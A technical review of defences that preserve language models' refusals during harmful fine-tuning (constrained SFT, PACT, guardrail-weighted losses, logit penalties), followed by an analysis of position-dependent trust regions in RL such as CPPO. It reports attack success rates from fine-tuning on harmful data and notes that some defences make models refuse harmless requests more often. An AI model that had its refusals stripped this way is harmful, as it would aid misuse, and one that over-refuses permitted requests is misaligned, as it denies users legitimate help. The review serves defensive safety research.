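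The weighted schedule is still safer against all three attacks than a uniform β of 0.5, and it is 2.6 points more accurate on GSM8K. Among the uniform values tested, a higher β made the attacks less successful but reduced GSM8K accuracy. If that trend holds between the tested values, a uniform β that matched the schedule's 37.4% accuracy would lie between 0.1 and 0.5 and be less safe than 0.5. But on Samsum and the database queries, uniform 0.5 scores within 0.3 points of the schedule. The advantage of weighting is therefore moderate and depends on how much the task requires the model to change.

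Qi and colleagues describe fine-tuning with a uniform β = 2 as safe but useless. GSM8K accuracy fell to 2.1%, from 25.5% before any training, whereas a constraint that only prevented learning would have left it unchanged. Perhaps the model learned part of the new answer format and mixed it with the old one. On the database queries, the same setting kept over 90% of the improvement from standard SFT. The GSM8K result shows that a strict uniform β can badly damage performance, but it is a poor guide to how much performance is usually lost.

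The ICLR version of the paper lacks two controls that would help establish the role of position. One would assign the same β values to randomly chosen positions, and the other would use β = 0.1 for the first five tokens and β = 2 for the rest. That version also keeps the number of restricted tokens at five throughout.

A random assignment would probably fail, since uniform 0.1 fails and five strict tokens in the middle of a long answer would leave the opening free to change. The effect of a late-weighted constraint is harder to predict. It would slow the learning of harmful content, but the model could still learn to open with compliance. The original Llama chat model gave harmful responses 42.1% of the time after being given five tokens of a harmful answer, so a late-weighted constraint might leave an attack success rate of around 40%. If the rate were much lower, the opening would matter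 less than the paper suggests.

### Other models and longer training

Later work confirms that the constraint helps on other models, but it usually protects them less than in the original results. An and colleagues tested it on three chat models. Besides the 100 harmful examples and Samsum, they trained on the unsafe part of BeaverTails, a much larger safety dataset, and measured attack success on 700 separate harmful requests. Each cell gives the attack success rate for standard SFT, then for constrained SFT.

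| Model | 100 harmful examples | BeaverTails | Samsum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 87.8% → 25.2% | 62.5% → 37.8% | 22.1% → 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.1% → 21.5% | 63.6% → 46.4% | 20.5% → 15.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 91.5% → 10.1% | 64.5% → 47.7% | 24.8% → 15.8% |

Only the Gemma-3 runs used warmup, so the Llama and Qwen figures understate what the full recipe can do. But the gain on BeaverTails is small in all three models, including Gemma-3. The loss slows the learning of harmful answers but does not limit it, so training for more steps on a larger harmful dataset would probably weaken the protection. The BeaverTails test also uses different requests and a different grading prompt, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

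An and colleagues object that developers set the β_t schedule by hand, assuming that harmful content starts at the first token of a training response. If it starts later, β_t is only 0.1 there, and the loss is close to that of ordinary SFT. For a similar reason, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), which compares defences on newer models, selects tokens by their relevance to safety.

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, tested constrained SFT under the name DeepAlign. They mixed harmful BeaverTails examples into the data for four ordinary tasks, at 10% of the total, and trained Llama-3.1-8B for 20 passes over the data. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. A moderation model judged the responses to 1,000 unseen harmful requests. On average, 70.7% were harmful after standard SFT and 25.1% after constrained SFT. Constrained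 SFT gave similar rates for Qwen2.5-7B (25.0%) and Gemma-1.1-7B (27.9%), averaged over several shares of harmful data. For Llama, the rate rose from 21.5% to 33.3% as the harmful share grew from 5% to 30%.

Two of the ordinary tasks, judging whether a film review is positive and sorting news articles by topic, have single-token answers, so the constraint covers the whole answer. Accuracy on these tasks dropped by 1.5 and 1.6 points, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the direct limit on output probabilities. In open-ended instruction-following, the model's win rate against a reference model fell further, from 43.9% to 33.6%. That test had only 105 prompts, so the estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that the constraint can also reduce performance on longer answers. On GSM8K, accuracy was five points higher with the constraint.

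Lu and colleagues' defence also constrains the start of the response, but it measures change on harmful requests instead of on the customer's data. For eight such requests, it penalises the squared distance between the trained and original models' final-layer states at the end of the prompt, which determine the probabilities of the first response token. This reduced the average rate of harmful responses to 5.7%. In the film-review experiment, applying the penalty to a single request reduced the rate to about 6%. Applying it at intermediate layers left the rate above 50%.

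This supports the idea that controlling the first token can preserve refusals, even over hundreds of training steps. It also suggests that constrained SFT is much less effective than it could be because it acts only on the training examples. However, the comparison does not isolate that factor, because the squared-distance penalty also pulls the model back toward its original state.

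## Choosing tokens by their role in refusals

A developer can restrict the words a model uses to refuse, wherever they appear, instead of restricting every word in the opening. PACT, the method in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, does this with a list of 50 tokens.

### How PACT builds and uses its list

The list comes from comparing a chat model with its base model. The chat model answers a set of harmful questions, and both models then predict each next token of those answers. The score of a vocabulary item v is its average gain in probability:

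d(v) = average over answers and positions of [ π_aligned(v | x, y_{<t}) − π_base(v | x, y_{<t}) ]

The list contains the 50 highest-scoring items. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the top ten are "I", "'m", the comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

The researchers tested the list on the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it answered harmful requests. Adding 5 to the logit of every listed item cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same to random items left it at 35.0%. Blocking the listed items raised the rate only from 33.5% to 41.5%. Pushing a model toward these items can make it refuse, but the base model often avoided harmful answers without them.

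During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty to the SFT loss. At each response position, it multiplies the original chat model's probability for each of the 50 items by d(v), then rescales the results to sum to one. It then computes the forward KL from this target to the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the same items, also rescaled. The penalty is the average of this KL over all response positions, and it enters the loss with a coefficient of 3.

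Because of the rescaling, the penalty does not depend on the total probability of the listed words. In the earlier three-word example, suppose "Sorry" and "I" are on the list, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.80 and 0.19. A fine-tuned model that gives them 0.08 and 0.019, and gives "Sure" 0.901, incurs no extra penalty because the ratio between the listed words is unchanged, even though the model now nearly always complies. The penalty must therefore protect refusals indirectly, through shared parameters. It does seem to protect them, since the listed words' logits at the first four positions fell much less with the penalty than without it.

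Another side effect of multiplying by d(v) is that the original model no longer minimises the penalty. The penalty instead pulls the fine-tuned model toward the highest-scoring words, so PACT can make a model refuse more than it did before fine-tuning.

The last part of the method changes the reference. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the chat model has to predict each token after text that already complies, which weakens its preference for refusing. PACT therefore runs the chat model a second time on the response so far, without the user's prompt, and mixes the two sets of logits. The share of the second set is

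c_t = σ( I_ft − I_post )

I_ft is the fraction of the 50 items needed to cover 90% of the fine-tuned model's rescaled probability, and I_post is the same fraction for the reference without the prompt. Both lie between 0.02 and 1, so c_t lies between 0.27 and 0.73, even for a harmless example. After the first N positions, c_t fades exponentially. Position therefore affects which reference PACT compares the model with, but the penalty has the same strength at every position.

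### The comparison with constrained SFT

The researchers fine-tuned several chat models on 4,500 GSM8K problems mixed with 500 harmful examples. A moderation model judged the fine-tuned models' responses to three sets of harmful requests. The last three columns give attack success rates.

| Model and training | GSM8K accuracy | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 56.56% | 1.60% | 3.00% | 7.00% |
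| Qwen2.5-7B, standard SFT | 81.65% | 71.25% | 52.50% | 94.50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, constrained SFT | 55.95% | 10.92% | 30.50% | 80.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PACT | 80.89% | 9.27% | 11.00% | 29.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 73.39% | 0.32% | 3.00% | 9.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard SFT | 75.59% | 81.47% | 51.00% | 87.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, constrained SFT | 77.56% | 61.34% | 38.35% | 78.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PACT | 75.82% | 0.96% | 0.50% | 0.00% |

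With constrained SFT, Qwen showed no measurable improvement on the task and still answered most HarmBench requests. Llama learned the task but lost most of its refusals. PACT was much safer on both models, with accuracy close to that of standard SFT, though Qwen still answered HarmBench requests about four times as often as before training. With PACT, Llama answered them less often than before training, which is consistent with the method pulling the model toward refusal words. The evaluation covers only task accuracy and harmful requests, so it would not detect whether the models also refuse more harmless requests.

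The accuracy gap on Qwen is specific to GSM8K. On film reviews and news topics, constrained SFT came within half a point of PACT's accuracy. However, its HarmBench rate was 45.5% on both tasks, compared with 20.5% and 13.5% for PACT.

The PACT researchers also trained differently from Qi and colleagues, in ways that probably hurt constrained SFT. They used LoRA and a batch size of 2 for three epochs, or about 7,500 updates. Qi and colleagues' attack with 100 harmful examples took 50 updates, and the constrained SFT loss only slows the learning of harmful answers. The PACT paper's training settings also don't mention warmup, which mattered a great deal for Llama-2, or give β values for the baseline.

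*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) gives independent evidence that the baseline is sensitive to such details. Its experiments include constrained SFT under the name Deep Token. On GSM8K with 5% harmful examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached 12.4% accuracy with constrained SFT, about 21 points below the 33.0% it reached with standard SFT, and 97% of its responses to HEx-PHI requests were unsafe. The PACT researchers trained the same model on the same task with 10% harmful examples, and its accuracy was only about three points lower with constrained SFT (43.7%) than with standard SFT (46.4%).

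Constrained SFT did better in *Shape it Up!* on Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the models Qi and colleagues had used. After training on purely harmful data, the model gave safe responses 87% of the time, compared with 13% after standard SFT. The β schedule probably needs tuning for each model, and nobody has compared PACT with constrained SFT tuned for Qwen2.5 or Llama-3.1.

### What the ablation supports

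The PACT researchers also added the parts of their method one at a time, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on news topics with 10% harmful data.

| Version, each adding to the one above | Accuracy | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL on the full vocabulary | 89.30% | 36.74% | 35.00% | 73.00% |
| KL on the 50 listed items only | 88.50% | 25.88% | 28.00% | 69.00% |
| Weighting by d(v) | 89.20% | 18.85% | 23.50% | 51.50% |
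| Mixing in the reference without the prompt | 88.70% | 6.71% | 5.50% | 10.50% |
| Fading the mix after N positions | 89.10% | 5.75% | 9.00% | 13.50% |

Restricting the penalty to the list helps on all three tests, but it lowers the HarmBench rate by only four points. Changing the reference helps far more, cutting that rate from 51.5% to 10.5%. Each version builds on the last, so none combines the mixed reference with a penalty on the full vocabulary. That combination might work just as well, in which case the list would be unnecessary.

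It is also unclear why the mixed reference works. The researchers attribute the gain to avoiding the influence of harmful prefixes, but the second reference is still conditioned on the harmful prefix and omits only the prompt. At the first token there is no prefix, so the prompt is the only sign that the request is harmful, and removing it should make the reference less likely to refuse.

Fading the mix has no clear benefit for safety. The improvement on StrongREJECT amounts to three of its 313 requests, while attack success rises by 3.5 points on JailbreakBench and by 3 on HarmBench. Safety is also about the same for N from 8 to 128. These results don't show whether a position-weighted penalty on the listed words would help, because only the reference varied by position.

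The main argument for using a list is that a penalty on the full vocabulary hinders learning. News topics are a poor test of this argument. All five versions score within a point of each other in accuracy. GSM8K, where a response is a worked solution, would have been more informative.

### Selecting by content

A word's role depends on its context. "Can" scores highly for Llama-3.1 because that model refuses with "I can't", but "I can" also begins an offer to help. The main method in *Shape it Up!* avoids word lists by using a guardrail model, a language model trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe. The guardrail reads each training response in steps of five tokens and gives a probability V that the text so far is safe. The loss for each of the five tokens it has just read is

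V · (−ln π(y_t | x, y_{<t})) + (1 − V) · λ · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

with λ = 0.5. Safe passages train the model almost as usual, while unsafe ones mainly hold it near the reference, wherever they occur.

On GSM8K with 5% harmful examples, the guardrail loss gave 36.4% accuracy and 85% safe responses on HEx-PHI. Using the same guardrail to discard unsafe examples gave 34.7% accuracy and 42% safe responses. In another test, every harmful training answer began with a harmless-sounding sentence that ran past the five token positions that constrained SFT strictly constrains. Constrained SFT then gave 6% safe responses, compared with 78% for the guardrail loss.

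The paper's theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results. It bounds the increase in harmful responses by a term that depends on the sequence KL plus the guardrail's rate of missed harm. But Pinsker's inequality already gives the first term for any fine-tuned model, so the theorem doesn't show that choosing tokens with a guardrail helps. The loss also barely limits the KL on passages that the guardrail classifies as safe.

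*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) scores each training token by the difference between its losses under two models, one with degraded safety and one trained for usefulness. It then drops the risky tokens from training, without using a word list. This removes the direct push toward harmful text, but the method has no KL penalty to pull the model back if training on the remaining tokens damages its refusals.

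### Chosen words and random ones

If a word's role matters, penalising changes to refusal words should work better than penalising changes to arbitrary words. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) uses three words chosen by hand from typical refusals: "I", "cannot" and "can't". Its penalty is the squared change in those words' logits at every position. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses 62.3% of the time without the penalty and 0.0% with it, even when the penalty covered only "I" or only "cannot". For Llama-3, penalising "I" and "cannot" together reduced the rate from 47.3% to 4.0%. However, Bach and Tran generally used a stronger penalty for riskier data, and a company may not be able to identify such data in advance.

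Safety also improved when Bach and Tran penalised random words instead, and they call the mechanism uncertain. Holding any logit in place may restrain the model's internal states in general, much as a smaller learning rate would. PACT's comparison with random words doesn't rule this out, because the researchers altered a model's output instead of training with a random list.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, ran a more direct comparison, though their method makes a reasoning model safer instead of keeping it near its starting point. The model writes a response, and a frozen copy with an added instruction about how to handle the request predicts each next token of it. For harmful requests, the instruction is to refuse. Training pulls the model's predictions toward the copy's, but only at positions that a lookup table classes as safety-critical. The table compares the most likely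 token under each of the two:

- A "pivot" is a turn such as "But" or "Wait" where the model would have carried on.
- An "intent" position shows a shift from doing the task to examining it, such as from "make" to "check".
- A "risk" position involves a word such as "illegal" or "refuse".

A large KL divergence is a poor sign that a token matters for safety. About 8% of tokens accounted for over 80% of the divergence between the model and the copy. The safety-critical classes made up 29.0% of those tokens and 48.3% of their divergence. The rest included punctuation, changes of wording, and places where both models favoured the same word with different probabilities. During training, the filter kept about 1.5% of all tokens, which carried only 7.3% of the total divergence.

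Liu and colleagues then trained on roughly 2% of tokens, chosen in three ways. Choosing by role worked best. The model resisted harmful requests 90.0% of the time when trained on the safety-critical classes, compared with 85.3% for the highest-KL tokens and 80.4% for random ones. But Qwen3-1.7B resisted 54.4% before this training, so training on random tokens produced nearly three quarters of the gain from choosing by role. Even training only where both the model and its copy favoured function words such as "the" raised the figure to 75.6%.

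The full method, which also adjusts how much of each response the model writes during training, reached 91.2% using about seven tokens per response. Training on every token used 654 tokens per response and reached 83.5%, with slightly lower scores on reasoning tests. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, however, the model refused 14.6% of harmless requests after training with the selective method, compared with 5.4% after training on every token and 1.4% before training.

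### Other languages and other ways of refusing

Word lists differ a good deal between models. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* gives the top ten items for four models, and only "I" appears in all four lists. Qwen's list contains "cannot", while Llama's contains "can" and "'t" as separate tokens. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) lists refusal words for two diffusion language models, which fill in a response over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The two models' top-ten lists share four exact entries, or six ignoring capitalization.

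Building a new list for each model is manageable. PACT repeats its scoring for each model, and Liu and colleagues have another language model sort words into classes for each model family. Their Qwen3 list worked on three training sets, with average resistance to harmful requests between 88% and 91%. Human annotators agreed with the list's classification of positions as safety-critical or not on 95% of sampled positions.

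All these published lists contain only English words, so they would miss a French refusal that opens with "Je ne peux pas". PACT would find those words only if the chat model answered some of the harmful questions in French. Even then, d(v) averages over all answers, so if a tenth of them are in French, a word that appears only in those answers gets a tenth of the score it would get from French answers alone. Separate lists for each language would avoid this, but harmful training data in one language may also damage refusals in another.

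A token list also works poorly when refusals follow no formula. A model might answer a request for counterfeit medicine by explaining how it endangers patients and suggesting a pharmacy. The words that mark the refusal then change with the topic, so each gets a low score when averaged over topics. Position is also unreliable, because such a response can begin much like a helpful one. A guardrail model can still classify the response as safe, provided it can handle the language and the subject.

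## Trust regions that are tighter early in a response

Reinforcement learning gives a reason for position-dependent limits that is unrelated to how a model words its refusals. In each round of training, the model learns from responses written by a slightly older copy of itself, called the rollout policy. The usual estimate of how much an update will help ignores how changing a token alters the text after it. Early tokens have more text after them, so CPPO, a method from June 2026, sets stricter limits on them. Like the methods it builds on, CPPO is a trust-region method, so it measures divergence from the rollout policy, not from the model before fine-tuning.

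### From a divergence constraint to a clipped ratio

Let μ be the rollout policy and π the policy in training. For the token at position t, let q_t be its probability under π divided by its probability under μ. An update multiplies the probability of a whole response by q₁q₂ … q_T, so the exact gain in expected reward is

J(π) − J(μ) = E_μ[ r(x, y) · (q₁q₂ … q_T − 1) ]

A product of thousands of ratios varies enormously from one sampled response to the next. Training programs therefore use a surrogate that adds up the changes:

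L(π) = E_μ[ r(x, y) · ( (q₁ − 1) + (q₂ − 1) + … + (q_T − 1) ) ]

Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 only if both of its two tokens are right, and the rollout policy μ gets each right half the time. An update produces a policy π that gets each right 60% of the time, a relative increase of 0.2. The expected reward rises from 0.25 to 0.36, a gain of 0.11, but the surrogate estimates the gain as 0.25 · (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.10. The missing 0.01 is the joint effect of the two changes, 0.25 · 0.2 · 0.2. Joint effects are negligible while π stays close to μ, but they can outweigh the changes' separate effects once π moves far from μ.

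*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), or TRPO, maximises a surrogate of this kind while limiting the KL divergence between the old and new policies. In the theory, the limit applies at every state, which for a language model means after every prefix. In practice, TRPO limits only the average KL, which performed about as well in the paper's experiments. Solving the constrained problem requires second-order information about the objective, which is difficult to obtain for large models.

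*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) replaces the constraint with clipping. Let A be the advantage, an estimate of how much better a response scored than expected. Each token contributes

min( q_t · A, clip(q_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where the clip function holds q_t between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The usual ε = 0.2 gives the 20% cap on rises in good responses, and a matching cap on falls in bad ones. Clipping never blocks an update that moves the ratio back toward one.

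The total variation between the two next-token distributions is half the average of |q_t − 1|, the ratio's distance from 1, over tokens drawn from μ. PPO uses |q_t − 1| from a single draw, so its estimate of the divergence is very noisy.

### Limiting the divergence of the whole distribution

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this estimate works badly with large vocabularies, because the ratio depends so heavily on how probable the token was to begin with. Their method, DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimisation), tests the divergence itself. Two of their examples show the difference:

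| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the rollout policy | 0.00001 | 0.99 |
| Probability under the trained policy | 0.001 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Probability moved | 0.00099 | 0.19 |
| PPO with ε = 0.2 | blocks a further rise | allows a further fall |
| DPPO with a limit of 0.15 | allows a further rise | blocks a further fall |

DPPO drops a token's term from the loss when the update would push the current policy's probability for that token further from the rollout policy's and the divergence D_t between their next-token distributions exceeds a threshold δ. Qi, Zhou and colleagues typically set δ to 0.15 or 0.2 for total variation and 0.05 for KL.

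Computing D_t over the full vocabulary takes too much memory, so DPPO approximates it. The simplest version groups all tokens except the sampled one, which makes the total variation |π(y_t) − μ(y_t)|. A finer version keeps the 20 most likely tokens and the sampled token separate and groups the rest. Like any grouping of outcomes, both can underestimate the true divergence but never overestimate it. The two versions gave similar results in training.

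Qi, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a trust region is necessary at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so stable training should have approached 100% accuracy. Training without a trust region eventually collapsed, while DPPO came close to 100%. A much weaker rule also prevented the collapse. It blocked an update only if the response had scored badly and the sampled token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, which was true of at most 0.5% of updates. Training collapsed again when they raised the cut-off to 0.8.

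Instability seems to come from a few very large shifts. This supports limiting divergence, but does not establish how that limit should vary by position, if at all. DPPO applies the same δ to every token in the response.

### Dropping whole responses

In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to masking single tokens. Removing a token from the loss doesn't change the distance between the two policies, and the surrogate's error depends on that distance. They argue that if the policies diverge too far at even one token, the whole response is unreliable evidence about the new policy.

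Their method computes the KL divergence at every token and discards the response if the largest value exceeds a limit. A variant uses the average instead. On Qwen3-8B-Base, training was stable with a limit of 0.05 on the maximum and with a limit of 0.001 on the average. Looser limits of 0.1 on the maximum and 0.002 on the average each failed alone but worked together, since the first catches isolated spikes and the second catches steady drift.

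Discarding responses by their largest divergence removes long responses more often than short ones. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, about 90% of 1,000-token responses are kept, but only 45% of 8,000-token ones. Li, Liu and colleagues propose a length-neutral version that averages the deviations of the sampled ratios, with weights that decrease toward the end of the response.

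Discarding responses does not bring the policies closer together either. The paper's guarantee requires the limit to hold after every prefix the model could reach, and if it did, the mask would never discard anything. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest using the share of accepted responses as a warning sign and recommend keeping it above 70%.

### Why the error bound depends on position

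The exact gain contains the product q₁q₂ … q_T, which splits into one term per token:

q₁q₂ … q_T − 1 = Σ_t (q_t − 1) · q_{t+1} … q_T

The surrogate replaces each product of later ratios with 1. In effect, it credits every changed token as though the rollout policy would write the rest of the response. The surrogate therefore differs from the true gain by

Δ = E_μ[ r(x, y) · Σ_t (q_t − 1) · (1 − q_{t+1} … q_T) ]

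To bound Δ, suppose that rewards lie between −ξ and ξ, and that the total variation at any token is at most ℓ. Let u_t be the average total variation at position t over prefixes from the rollout policy. The derivation then has three steps.

1. The average size of q_t − 1 is 2u_t, by the link between ratios and total variation.
2. The average size of 1 − q_{t+1} … q_T is twice the total variation between the two policies' distributions over the rest of the response.
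3. Imagine both policies writing that rest side by side from the same prefix, with their random choices arranged to agree as often as possible. At each token they separate with a probability of at most ℓ. Over the T − t remaining tokens, the chance that they separate is at most (T − t) · ℓ, and this chance is also an upper limit on the total variation in step 2.

Multiplying these factors and summing over positions gives

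|Δ| ≤ 4ξℓ · Σ_t (T − t) · u_t

The coefficient on each token's divergence is thus proportional to the number of tokens still to come. In an 8,000-token response, the coefficient is 7,999 units at the first token, about half that in the middle, and zero at the last. If a uniform rule lets the divergence at every token reach δ, the sum is 2ξT(T − 1)δ², which grows with the square of the response length.

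### How CPPO sets its limits

In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) turn this bound into a masking rule called cumulative prefix-divergence policy optimisation (CPPO). CPPO keeps DPPO's measure of divergence but changes the limits in two ways.

The position weights fall in a straight line from 1 at the first token to w_min at the last:

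w_t = 1 − (1 − w_min) · (t − 1)/(T − 1)

An update that pushes a token further from the rollout policy must satisfy w_t D_t ≤ δ, or equivalently D_t ≤ δ/w_t. Mao and colleagues use w_min = 0.8 throughout, and δ = 0.15 for all but their largest model. With δ = 0.15, the limit on total variation starts at 0.15 and relaxes only to 0.1875 as w_t falls from 1 to 0.8.

The limit loosens very gradually. In an 8,000-token response, it is still 0.153 after the first tenth, and the limits at the first and sixth tokens differ by about 0.00002. The constrained SFT schedule, by contrast, cuts its coefficient by a factor of twenty between the fifth and sixth tokens. Compared with DPPO at the same δ, CPPO's weights leave the first token's limit unchanged and loosen all the others.

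The second change is a budget for the prefix. Let S_{t−1} be the sum of the weighted divergences w_j D_j over the tokens before t, and W_{t−1} the sum of their weights. CPPO compares w_t D_t with the threshold

c_t = min{ δ, δ + δ_b · W_{t−1} − S_{t−1} }

The threshold stays at δ unless the weighted average divergence of the earlier tokens exceeds δ_b, in which case the threshold drops by the excess. For the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B, δ_b is 0.015, a tenth of δ.

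The algorithm goes through a finished response from left to right, with both running sums starting at zero. At each token, the program

1. computes w_t and the weighted divergence w_t D_t;
2. computes c_t from the tokens before it;
3. keeps the token's term in the loss if the update moves its probability back toward the rollout policy, or if w_t D_t ≤ c_t, and drops it otherwise;
4. adds w_t D_t and w_t to the running sums, whether or not it dropped the term.

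An example is a five-token response with δ = 0.15, δ_b = 0.015 and w_min = 0.8, in which every update pushes its token further from the rollout policy.

| t | D_t | w_t | w_t D_t | c_t | CPPO | Position weights alone | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.150 | keep | keep | keep |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.038 | 0.065 | keep | keep | keep |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.108 | 0.041 | drop | keep | keep |
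| 4 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.017 | −0.053 | drop | keep | keep |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.136 | −0.058 | drop | keep | drop |

At the third token, the sums so far are S₂ = 0.138 and W₂ = 1.95, so the threshold is 0.15 + 0.015 · 1.95 − 0.138 = 0.041. The token's divergence of 0.12 exceeds this threshold, although it is well below DPPO's limit. That divergence still counts toward the budget and makes the next threshold negative, so even the small change at the fourth token exceeds it. The position weights matter only at the fifth token, whose divergence of 0.17 lies between 0.15 and 0.1875.

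The budget has a much larger effect on early tokens than the weights do. In a long response, two opening tokens with a divergence of 0.15 use up the allowance of about the first 20 tokens, so the threshold stays below 0.15 until about token 20, even if nothing else diverges. Later spikes matter less because a long prefix with low divergence leaves allowance unused. If the first 1,000 tokens have an average divergence of 0.005, the unused allowance is about 10, enough for roughly 70 consecutive tokens at the full limit. A budget with equal weights would have nearly the same effect. *EPIC* limits prefixes in a similar way, using KL.

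For base models, Mao and colleagues loosen the budget further, because these models diverge a lot at the start of training. They set δ_b for each response to the 90th percentile of that response's divergences, clipped to between 0.02 and 0.04. Within that range, a response that has diverged more gets a larger budget, which partly offsets the tightening the budget is meant to provide.

### Results on competition mathematics

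Mao and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested them on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American competition for school students. They sampled 16 answers per problem, and the table shows average accuracy in percent. The two masking columns show results for the whole-response rules of Li, Liu and colleagues.

| Model | GRPO | Masking by maximum | Masking by average | DPPO | CPPO | Gain over DPPO |
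|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.91 | 25.21 | 26.87 | 28.19 | 31.88 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 8.89 | 9.72 | 11.70 | 10.90 | 12.78 | 1.88 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.96 | 26.73 | 27.98 | 28.89 | 31.11 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 38.19 | 20.27 | 48.96 | 49.23 | 54.79 | 5.56 |

DPPO and CPPO used the same approximation of divergence and the same δ for each model, so the comparison isolates the effect of the new limits. DPPO was not always the strongest baseline, though. CPPO led the best of the six baselines by 3.06, 0.91, 1.39 and 5.56 points.

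The evidence for the smaller gains is weak. Mao and colleagues report no error bars and no repeated runs with different random seeds. Each score covers 90 problems, 30 from each of three AIME editions, and random variation in the sampled answers alone gives it a standard error of up to about 1.3 points. Variation between training runs adds to this error.

They also chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on the same three exams whose results they report. Picking the highest point of a noisy curve inflates scores, and does so more for methods whose accuracy fluctuates more. The procedure does not obviously favour CPPO, because they chose from the same number of training steps for every method. Using a separate set of problems to choose the checkpoint would have avoided the inflation.

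Still, CPPO scored higher than DPPO in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and exam, though in one of these by only 0.01 points, and scored 0.83 points lower in the twelfth. Its curves on the base models also stayed above DPPO's for most of training. Some real improvement seems likely, at least on the largest model.

Mao and colleagues attribute the large gain on the 30-billion-parameter model to its longer response limit of 16,000 tokens instead of 8,000. That fits the theory, but this run also took eight gradient steps per batch, compared with two for the smallest models and four for the 8-billion-parameter one. More steps per batch move the policy further from the rollout policy, which would make any better trust region more useful. The experiments don't separate the two explanations.

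Mao and colleagues ran ablations to find which part of CPPO produces the gain. On the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B, the position weights alone and the prefix budget alone both beat DPPO, and the full method did best. They show these results only as training curves. The gain from the weights alone is hard to interpret because that version is never stricter than DPPO. Its limit averages about 0.167 over a response, so it may have done better simply because DPPO's limit of 0.15 was too strict.

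A further control on the same model addresses this objection by keeping each response's set of limits but assigning them to positions at random. The ordered schedule did better than the shuffled one, which Mao and colleagues take as proof that the order of the limits matters, not just their variety. This is the most direct test of position in a trust region so far, but one pair of curves on one small model is weak evidence. Under the token rule, shuffling affects only tokens with divergences between 0.15 and 0.1875, and it would be surprising if so few decisions clearly affected accuracy. Mao and colleagues did not test a schedule that is loose early and strict late, which would be a stronger test.

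The evidence for the prefix budget is somewhat stronger. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Mao and colleagues replaced total variation with KL and set the limits to 0.1 for a token and 0.002 for the average, and CPPO still beat DPPO. When they applied the same limits to whole responses, discarding any that broke either one, accuracy only matched DPPO's. The way CPPO applies the limits therefore seems to matter more than their values. However, this control changes two things at once, because it also discards whole responses instead of single tokens.

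### What the bound can justify

CPPO's theorem states that the true gain is at least the surrogate minus

2ξT(T − 1) · δ · δ_b / w_min

For 8,000-token responses, rewards between −1 and 1, and the settings for Qwen3-1.7B, this error term is about 360,000. With a uniform limit, the error term is 2ξT(T − 1)δ², or about 2.9 million. CPPO's bound is eight times tighter, but average reward can't change by more than 2, so neither bound guarantees that an update will increase it. At best, the theory suggests how the limits should vary with token position.

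Other bounds in this family have the same problem. Li, Liu and colleagues calculate that the classical bound is 1,677 for 4,096 tokens, even when the KL at each token is at most 0.0001. They derive much tighter bounds, the best of which is 4.1 in their example. Because their rewards lie between 0 and 1, that bound guarantees nothing either.

The suggested shape does not come from the weights either. In CPPO's error term, a smaller w_min makes the bound worse because it lets late tokens diverge more. Setting w_min = 1, which removes the position weights, would make the term 20% smaller. The improvement over the uniform rule comes entirely from δ_b, the limit on average divergence. Mao and colleagues also calculate that enforcing that limit on every prefix, instead of only on the complete response, gains at most a factor of two.

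Without the budget, the order of the limits doesn't affect the bound. Let ℓ_t be the limit at position t. If every token reaches its limit, the bound becomes 4ξ times the sum of ℓ_s · ℓ_t over all pairs of positions, and shuffling the limits leaves that sum unchanged. In the two-token example, the surrogate missed the product of the two changes, which depends equally on both tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues also derive a bound from how far the prefixes before each token have shifted, and its coefficient is t − 1, which is largest at the end. If the ordered schedule does beat the shuffled one, this argument can't explain why. Perhaps early tokens in a solution more often determine the approach to the problem.

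The coefficient also grows linearly only if the divergences are very small. Total variation can't exceed 1, so the factor (T − t) · ℓ should stop growing when it reaches 1. At CPPO's loosest limit of 0.1875, that happens six tokens from the end, and every earlier token has the same coefficient. For the coefficient to keep growing back to the start of an 8,000-token response, ℓ would have to be below about 1/8,000, more than a thousand times smaller than δ.

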